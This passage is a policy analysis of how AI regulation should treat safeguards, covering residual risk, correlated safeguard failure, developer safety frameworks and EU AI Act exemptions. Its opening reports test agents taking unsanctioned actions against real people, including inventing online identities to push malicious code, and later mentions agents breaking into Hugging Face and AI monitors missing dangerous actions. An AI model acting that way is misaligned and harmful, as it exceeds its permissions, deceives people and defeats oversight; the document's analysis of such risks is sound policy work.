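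In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 such tests on seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. The agents had internet access and had to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent invented online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

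OpenAI (2026) stresses that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how models ordinarily behave in public use. AISI agrees that its setup did not reflect public release, and adds that misconfigured instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The results still matter for residual risk because developers' staff, vetted partners and evaluators may use models with fewer safeguards. AISI warns of harm arising in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". The research institute IAPS notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had an earlier Mythos model in internal use for at least six weeks before announcing it.

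Tests with the safeguards on measure how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get harmful help from the product as released. AISI recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, so that there is something definite to test. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows how the results could support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

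A regulator needs both results to estimate e. Suppose testers complete 80 of 100 harmful tasks with the safeguards off and 4 with them on. If every task represents the same amount of risk, the safeguards remove 1 − 4/80, or 95%, of the risk from attackers like those testers. A regulator can infer little from this estimate about attackers with more time or a better jailbreak.

Errors in the two tests tend to make the model look safer than it is, because testers can miss abilities the model has and jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places that model at the company's Critical level for cyber capability and reports separately on stronger protections and tests of resistance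 to jailbreaks.

### Equal averages with different worst cases

Residual risk is an average over what might happen, and an average can hide how a safeguard fails. Return to the model with 100 units of inherent risk and a classifier that reliably removes 95% of public misuse. Its residual risk is 43 units. Now suppose that a second model has the same inherent risk and depends on a single control, which has a 95% chance of blocking all public misuse and a 5% chance of failing completely. Its residual risk is 40 units if the control works and 100 if it does not. The average is

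0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43.

A regulator comparing averages would treat the two models alike. But if the limit for the lighter class were 50 units, the first model would stay below it, while the second would have a one in twenty chance of being at double the limit. The regulator might not find out that the second model had exceeded the limit until after the harm had begun.

Safety margins are the usual remedy. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a margin that allows for people circumventing or deactivating mitigations, but that developers' frameworks often lack one. Caputo and colleagues would widen the margin where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is more severe. But adding a small percentage to the average would not distinguish the two models above. A regulator could instead ask for the residual risk with the most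 important control disabled. The second model would then count as 100 units, and so would the first if its classifier were its only protection, though an effective second safeguard would lower the figure.

### When layered safeguards fail together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers typically combine several controls as complementary layers. Engineers often call this the Swiss cheese model, because every layer has holes but harm gets through only where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, but cautions that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

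The benefit of layering safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

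Partial correlation does much of the same damage. If two layers each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their failures were independent. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. Assuming every attack carries the same risk, the 60 units of public misuse would fall to 0.15 units in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

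Safeguards on AI models can fail together for several reasons. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on recognising a request as harmful, so an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces may defeat both. Classifiers and account checks both run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights escapes both. Safeguards built from language models may also share blind spots learned from similar training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous agent actions much more often than they would if their errors were independent, while the errors of a judge and a set of fixed rules were close to independent.

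A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer who tests each layer separately and multiplies the failure rates. Testers need to attack the whole set of safeguards at once. A weaker layer of a different kind may add more protection than another good classifier. The layers on the public service can raise only e, so in the example they would still leave 40 units of risk from theft, internal use and training, however well they work together.

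## How AI developers' own frameworks link safeguards to capability levels

AI developers have faced the same choice between inherent and residual risk in their own safety frameworks. Most of the large developers now use inherent risk to set a model's level and residual risk to decide whether to release it. Safeguards usually don't change the level, but they can make release permissible.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, all of which use the idea of a capability level (many call it a threshold). A capability level describes a model ability that would pose a severe risk unless the developer took new precautions. The developer tests the model for that ability. If the model reaches the level, the developer applies the safeguards required at that level and checks that they work. Someone in the company then decides whether to release the model.

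In the earlier example, testers completed 80 of 100 harmful tasks with a model's safeguards off and 4 with them on. Under this procedure, the result with safeguards off helps set the capability level, and the result with them on counts towards the release decision. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out the release decision most plainly. Anthropic could deploy a model either because its abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or because it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. A model released on the second basis was still past the threshold.

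### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. The latest version of its framework that Google DeepMind listed in July was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Meta replaced its 2025 Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it applied to Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes new safety cases and a safety review before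 a model moves from one stage to the next. No replacement framework seems to have appeared by early December, so version 2 is probably still in force, supplemented by the newer practices.

| Developer | What sets the level | Before or after safeguards? | What the level requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate research; for sabotage, also how people use the model | Before; Anthropic reports the remaining risk separately | Classifiers, access controls, security, monitoring | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
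| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Before | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities that could cause severe harm without further mitigation | Before | Security and deployment measures, with a safety case | A corporate governance body |
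| Meta | Thresholds tied to threat models | Meta tests both ways | Mitigations before release | Company leadership, under the 2025 framework |

### What sets the level

Anthropic defines its two weapons thresholds by the people a model could help, and neither definition mentions whether the model would refuse. A model meets the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the second if it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic's example is a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a novel weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

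OpenAI uses two capability levels in each of its three areas. High covers abilities that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended targets and work out how to attack them, without a human directing every stage.

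Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has the most explicit wording, defining its Critical Capability Levels for models without additional mitigations. The 2026 version makes "Inherent Risk Assessment" a separate step before mitigation and adds a lower set of Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The company therefore has to start work on safeguards earlier, and both tiers depend on capability.

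Anthropic's policy contains one exception. It lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and the threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on usage. This threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic could keep a capable model below the threshold by denying it that access, so a restriction on use would change the model's level as well as satisfy a requirement.

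There is good reason to treat sabotage differently, because the danger depends partly on what the model can access. A model with no access to code, training runs or safety tests has very little to sabotage. By contrast, a model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen still has that capability after the developer adds a classifier. But a level that depends on access can change whenever an engineer grants a new permission, so it is only meaningful if someone keeps track of permissions.

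Meta's practice is weaker evidence than that of the other three developers for a fixed level that safeguards do not change. Meta's 2025 framework graded a model by risk rather than by ability. If Meta judged the risk high, it would not release the model until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate, so safeguards could lower a model's grade. Meta evaluated Muse Spark both before and after applying mitigations, which is compatible with either approach.

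### Which safeguards a level calls for

Once a model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold, the company undertakes to maintain a package that it calls its ASL-3 protections, after its "AI Safety Levels". The package includes:

- classifiers at least as robust as the first version of what it calls its Constitutional Classifiers;
- access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from those classifiers;
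- continuing searches for jailbreaks, including bounties for people who report them;
- controls against theft of the weights.

For a model past the second threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends a considerably higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks guarding against the misuse of stolen weights would need security roughly at the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

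Until October 2024, Anthropic used the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to describe both models and safeguards. Since then, the term has referred only to a set of safeguards. The change let Anthropic match safeguards to particular abilities instead of to broad categories of model. It also removed an ambiguity, because "ASL-3" could otherwise mean either that a model was dangerous or that it was well guarded. A statute that used one scale for both danger and safeguards would be ambiguous in the same way.

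OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs before it relies on them. This gap is serious because two reviewers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards were good enough, and nothing in the framework would settle the matter. Google DeepMind is more definite about security. The 2026 version of its framework requires a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to RAND's second level.

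Release mode has its main effect at this stage. Under Anthropic's October 2024 rules, a model past the relevant threshold had to withstand intensive adversarial testing before general release. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic instead required access controls and monitoring. OpenAI similarly says it relies more on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model, and more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls once people are using it. Both companies vary the safeguards according to who has access, without having to give the model a new level.

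### When safeguards could lower the score

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), instead used two risk scores for each model, from low to critical, in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Testers based the first score on the worst the model could do without mitigations, including in versions tuned for the dangerous task. For the second, they repeated the tests with mitigations in place. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its second score was medium or lower in every area, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

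A developer could therefore get a better score by adding safeguards. OpenAI counted refusals, removing hazardous training data and restricting a model to trusted users as mitigations, so release mode could also improve the score. The second score is the closest example in these frameworks for a legislature that wants safeguards to lower a model's designation.

OpenAI used the score after mitigation for some requirements and the score before mitigation for others. A high score before mitigation was enough to require tighter security around the weights, because a stolen copy would come without its classifiers.

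The 2025 version dropped the second score. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, now reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises the company's leaders on deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises objections to the new text but describes it as clearer about how evaluations and mitigations fit together.

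OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 rules may lead to the same release decision, because both require OpenAI to conclude that its safeguards are good enough, but they differ in what is on record afterwards. Suppose a model scores high in cybersecurity without safeguards and medium with them. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have deployed it as a medium-risk model. Under the 2025 rules, it stays at High, so anyone who learns that a classifier has failed already knows how capable the model behind it is.

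### Three classifications in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definite proof that the model met the threshold, but chose the higher level as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

Safety experts then told Fortune that OpenAI had omitted safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at this level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI's interpretation required less of it, and no outside body had the authority to decide whether it was right. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly ran independently for days, which, as Fortune points out, would seem to meet the standard for autonomy.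 Those were different models, so the breach does not settle what OpenAI was required to do in February, but it suggests that the condition had become easy to meet within months.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level above. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. Without waiting for a firm finding, it required its strictest security for any work involving Astra, paused the workloads that did not yet comply, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, including uses outside training. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce its answers) of the uses it covers. Customers could not yet use Astra, so these were safeguards during development, which version 2 requires at Critical.

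OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical designation on 1 September and released a restricted version of the model that month. It had trained Astra to resist harmful cyber requests and would monitor the model's activity. An OpenAI vice president warned that these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" (Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*). OpenAI's rules allowed the release because of the safeguards, but Astra kept its Critical designation.

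To release Astra under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to score the model, with its safeguards in place, as no more than medium in cybersecurity. That score would have depended entirely on the strength of the safeguards, and it would have been an awkward description of a model that can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems on its own. The 2025 rules let OpenAI say that the model was extremely capable and that its safeguards were adequate, and outsiders can examine those two claims separately.

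In November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra has the same rating, although its public version blocks much of this kind of work and GPT-6 Cyber is available only to vetted customers.

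The third case is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the first of its two weapons thresholds, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. Because it reached CB-1, Opus 5.5 needs the ASL-3 protections, and good classifiers cannot bring it back below the threshold. The CB-2 finding also concerns ability. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace a rare specialist in a project that might last for months, which no short test can establish directly.

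Anthropic had revised its definition of that threshold in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The company therefore set the threshold, changed it and, four months later, decided whether a new product crossed it, though the revision may well have improved the definition. Under Anthropic's own plans, crossing CB-2 would mainly extend protections of similar strength to more uses, but under its recommendations for the industry, the same finding would call for much stronger security.

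### Who makes the judgement

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployments that depend on it. They do this in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In the report, they must assess the risk that remains from each threat after mitigation and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision, but Anthropic needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

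Outsiders have a narrower role. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request one. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but under the policy it does not cover "substantive outcomes". Reviewers could therefore find that Anthropic followed every step for Opus 5.5 without assessing whether its conclusion about CB-2 was right.

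OpenAI's leaders make the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, OpenAI began admitting outside researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This should give the public better evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but it does not give the assessors a veto over release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left the decision to a corporate governance body, which had to find the safety case adequate before general release.

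### What a legislator may infer

The frameworks are good evidence that a regulator can assess a model's class separately from the adequacy of its safeguards. Three of the four developers routinely do this, although they know their own safeguards better than anyone and could have written rules that let a good classifier lower a dangerous model's level. OpenAI did write such rules and then abandoned them. Under the rules that replaced them, a company can still release a very capable model, so a high level need not amount to a ban.

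This supports classifying models by inherent risk and making adequate safeguards a condition of release. It is weaker evidence on whether a well-guarded model should have lighter legal duties. A high level in a company's framework triggers safeguards that the company chose, and may even help sell a product such as GPT-6 Cyber. A legal designation can bring audits, reports to a regulator and fines. A developer might accept a high level in its own framework and still reasonably want relief from some of the duties that come with a legal designation.

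The levels would also make a poor legal trigger if a legislature copied them into law. Most depend on tests of a trained model, so a law would still need an earlier filter, such as compute. The companies can also rewrite the levels at any time. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as "voluntary", and in July it revised its threshold for automated research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a statute tied designation to each company's current thresholds, a company could change its legal position by editing its own document.

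So far the developers have kept their own safety frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its duties under California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A legislature can thus require a company to have and follow a framework without using the company's capability levels to decide who the law covers.

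Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties, rather than developers, make the final judgement. It says they would probably be best at deciding which developers must provide a risk analysis and which of those developers' safety arguments are adequate. The first decision is about designation, and the second, about safeguards, arises only for developers already in scope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The frameworks record what these companies are willing to do, which each company can at present change.

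## Whether a required safeguard can be grounds for exemption

In its own framework, a developer can keep a safeguard whatever level it gives a model. Under a law, the designation may be what obliges the developer to have the safeguard at all. This leads to a circularity argument against letting safeguards take a model out of its class. Applied to the systemic-risk class in the EU AI Act, it has five premises:

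1. Because a model is in the class, its provider must mitigate the model's systemic risks.
2. The provider adopts a safeguard to meet this duty.
3. The provider cites the safeguard as a reason to take the model out of the class.
4. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class and the duty to mitigate ends.
5. No other legal duty obliges the provider to keep the safeguard.

The provider may therefore lawfully remove the safeguard that qualified its model for exemption. In the earlier example, a model has 100 units of inherent risk, and a classifier reduces it to 43. If a regulator exempted every model below 50 units, the provider could switch off the classifier once the model was exempt, since it costs money to run and turns away some legitimate customers. The risk would then return to 100.

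A provider might keep the classifier anyway to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. The argument is only that the law cannot rely on this. Under the argument, safeguards could still count in other ways, as long as they do not end the duty that requires them.

### Paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission reaches the same result in paragraph 40 of its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The paragraph covers a provider that accepts its model has high-impact capabilities but argues that the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" as grounds for this argument, because the model "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". The provider can still count those mitigations towards its duty under Article 55.

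This reasoning treats systemic risk as inherent risk, which a provider could dispute. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and sufficiently good safeguards might make serious effects hard to foresee. The best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk. If the term covered only the risk left after mitigation, a provider whose safeguards worked perfectly would have no systemic risk and therefore no duty to keep the safeguards. Parliament and the Council probably did not intend that result.

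Providers notify the Commission around the start of training, so without the reference to planned mitigations, a provider could also win an exemption by promising classifiers for a model that does not yet exist.

Like the rest of the guidelines, paragraph 40 is not binding, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. A provider that still disagreed could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which might read "specific characteristics" in Article 52 more broadly than the Commission does.

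A strict rule on leaving the class becomes more burdensome as the class grows. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Their suggestions included updating the threshold, using capability-related criteria and giving providers a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. Those changes would remove from the class models that are no longer among the most advanced, without requiring the Commission to exempt an advanced model because of its safeguards.

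### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems raise the same question about human oversight. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. A provider might argue that its hiring system is safe enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules because a recruiter checks every recommendation.

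Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose, which determines its class. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a provider that cited oversight as grounds for exemption would be using its compliance with Article 14 to argue that Article 14 does not apply.

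The parallel with systemic risk is close but imperfect, because a provider can choose a system's purpose but cannot change what a very capable model can do by narrowing its stated purpose. A provider can keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class by limiting its intended uses, provided the limits are clear and consistent in the contracts, instructions and marketing. According to the European Commission, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales material promotes it.

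Under the high-risk rules, human review can also help a system qualify for exemption. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. For instance, a public authority might use a system to compare officials' completed benefit decisions with earlier ones and flag inconsistencies. Such a system can be exempt if its provider does not intend it to replace or influence the officials' assessments "without proper human review". The European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the evidence behind the original decision.

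This exception avoids the circularity because review is one of its conditions. If the provider redesigned the system to overrule officials without review, the exception would no longer apply. The Commission still warns that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. Review supports an exemption when the system already has a limited role. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work, cannot use the exception.

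The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. A final version does not seem to have appeared, although *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expected one by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable and that the final guidelines will not be binding either. The Commission could still change its wording on human involvement, but Article 14 would require oversight regardless.

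### Where the argument can fail

Premise 5 is false if the exemption itself obliges the provider to keep the safeguard. Providers must notify the European Commission again when the facts behind an exemption change, which comes close to such an obligation. If the Commission had exempted a model because of its classifiers, a plan to switch them off would presumably count as a change in those facts.

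But a duty to notify the Commission is weaker than a duty to keep the classifiers. Notification also works better for deliberate changes than for failures. A newly published jailbreak may defeat the classifiers without the provider changing anything, and a provider that no longer has to test its model may not notice.

A safer exemption would require the provider to keep the classifiers, test them regularly and report failures, but these are many of the duties the provider hoped to escape. The exemption would mainly remove duties unrelated to the classifiers, such as protecting the weights from theft, and having classifiers is no reason to relax those. So a conditional exemption can avoid the circularity, but the more fully it does so, the closer it comes to keeping the model in the class with a few lighter duties.

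Premise 2 is false if the provider adopted the safeguard before it had any duty to do so. A company that has always screened for misuse could argue that it would keep screening after an exemption, since the law was never its reason for doing so. This prediction may be right, but the screening would be voluntary and the company could stop at any time. Premise 5 therefore still holds, and the Commission would be relying on the company's good intentions.

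It would also be hard to establish which safeguards predate the duty. The model described earlier, which needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would pass the EU threshold about 28% of the way through training. By then the provider has selected the training data and may have classifiers from earlier models, but it has probably not started refusal training. Companies also know the law when they plan a model, so a safeguard that predates the duty may still be a response to it.

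The circularity argument is weakest when the provider cannot remove the safeguard. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, ending the provider's legal duty does not give the model that information. Filtering the training data is the safeguard that comes closest to being impossible to remove.

### Filtered training data

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts data curation as evidence about a model's capabilities. But in the code of practice, the AI Office lists filtering and cleaning training data first among its examples of safety mitigations. Mitigations cannot support an exemption under paragraph 40.

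Choosing between these based on why the provider filtered the data would give perverse results. Suppose one company removes virology papers to prevent misuse, and another never had them because it couldn't get a licence from the publishers. If the two models end up with the same abilities, they are equally dangerous, but only the more careful company's model would be put in the heavier class.

Asking what the model can do makes more sense and also fits the guidelines, because paragraph 40 applies only when a provider accepts that its model has high-impact capabilities. If a provider instead argues that filtering left its model without such capabilities, the Commission will judge that claim on benchmark results and similar evidence.

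Regulators would then need a test for whether an ability is missing. The code of practice suggests one by requiring evaluators to try at least as hard as likely misusers would to draw out a model's abilities, using methods such as extra training, better prompts and access to tools. Refusal training would usually fail such a test, because further training can undo it. Filtering would pass if the model still could not do the task after these efforts, even with a search tool and a few papers.

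A filtered model that passes may still match the most advanced models in everything else, and so stay in the class. Its provider could argue that the model is highly capable but has lost the knowledge that made it dangerous. Paragraph 40 may rule out this argument, since it relies on a mitigation.

The argument would probably fail on the facts too. The AI Office tells providers to assess four specified systemic risks:

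- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Removing virology reduces part of the first risk and leaves the other three largely unchanged. Whether removing it counts as "mitigation" or "lower capability" therefore matters most for a more specialised model, or for duties that address one risk at a time.

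A provider can also reverse filtering more easily than the phrase "never learned" suggests, because it has the computing power and can obtain the missing texts. However, it would have to train the model further to add the knowledge, and if the model had been exempted because of filtering, the provider would have to notify the Commission of that plan. Filtering is therefore a better basis for an exemption than a classifier, because reversing it takes a deliberate step that leaves a record.

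### How the Code of Practice counts safeguards

The code's safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class. Safeguards help determine whether a provider may release a model in this class. The provider identifies and analyses each systemic risk, then uses risk tiers that it sets itself to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define the tiers by capability but can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict, withhold or recall the model.

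Release mode counts here too, as the AI Office's examples of mitigations include limiting API access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful retraining, given how the provider plans to release the model. The more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. In testing, the provider must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

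The provider sends the AI Office a report that compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If the provider later plans to loosen a classifier so far that those reasons fail, it must repeat the full assessment before releasing the change. The safeguard makes the release permissible, and the provider must continue to maintain it.

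The code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. To serve as a reference, a model must have reached the market before the code's publication, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The newer model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

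1. The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the newer model could cause the harm.
2. The newer model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially, and the provider has no other reason to expect an increase.

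| Duty under the code | What changes for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | The provider may skip this for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The provider may skip this for the risk in question |
| Update the report at least every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | The provider may skip this if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
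| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The provider need not publish one |

Safeguards matter mainly to the third condition. A model with weaker safeguards than the reference may fail it, but stronger safeguards cannot offset much greater abilities, because the model would still fail the second condition. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, would probably not qualify by comparison with the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its general abilities are greater, even if its safeguards keep it from giving users any more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same abilities as Fable but weaker safeguards, so if Anthropic compared the two, it would have to show that vetting Mythos's users prevents a material increase in risk.

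The code relaxes its security duties on other grounds. A provider must protect a model's weights until it deletes or publishes them, because published weights no longer need protection from theft. A model is also exempt from these duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped for the newer model. That is a long time if the cause is a jailbreak that people can use immediately. During that time, the provider must still monitor the newer model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents, because that model has remained in the class.

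## The case for rewarding safeguards with lighter obligations

The circularity argument concerns safeguards that a designation already requires, but a developer can also add safeguards voluntarily, such as screening requests in an area that no rule covers. If the developer's duties depend only on training compute, these extra safeguards bring it no legal benefit. The incentive argument for a safeguard credit is that developers will then build fewer safeguards than the public would want, because they pay the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to other people.

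### How large a credit has to be

Suppose an extra safeguard costs a developer 4 units, counting staff, computing and the customers it turns away. It brings the developer 1 unit of private benefit, such as a better reputation. A developer that looks only at its own costs will adopt the safeguard if

private benefit + credit ≥ cost,

so the credit must be worth at least 3. Suppose also that the safeguard would spare the public 10 units of expected harm. Without a credit, the developer would lose 3 units by adopting it, and the public would go without protection worth more than twice what it costs.

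The credit relieves developers of other duties, which may have been protecting someone. If lifting those duties exposes the public to d units of harm, the public's net gain is 10 − d. Dropping a report that duplicates another might add no harm, but dropping the duty to secure the model's weights might add more than 10 units.

If the law already requires the safeguard, the developer must spend the 4 units anyway, so the credit adds no safety. The developer still saves on other duties, and the public loses d.

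The same thing happens, less visibly, when a developer would have adopted the safeguard for its own reasons. Suppose ten developers claim the credit and six of them already had the safeguard. The public gains 40 units from the other four but loses d for each of the ten, so the credit makes the public safer only if d is below 4. This is a realistic concern with misuse classifiers, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use under their own frameworks. The incentive argument is stronger for safeguards that developers know how to build but rarely do.

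A credit can reward safeguards that nobody has invented yet, which a legislature could not do by requiring specific safeguards that regulators already know about. This advantage is smaller when the alternative is a broad duty to mitigate risk, like the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, because such a duty also lets the developer choose the method. A credit would add most where a developer has already met that kind of duty and could cheaply do more.

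### What a regulator could offer

| Reward | What the developer gains | What the public may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower designation | Relief from every duty that comes with the heavier class | Protections unrelated to the safeguard, such as weight security |
| Fewer reports or tests | Savings on particular duties | Some information about the model |
| Faster review | An earlier release | Little, if the review is equally thorough |
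| Liability protection | Lower expected damages | Compensation for victims, and some of the developer's reason to stay careful |

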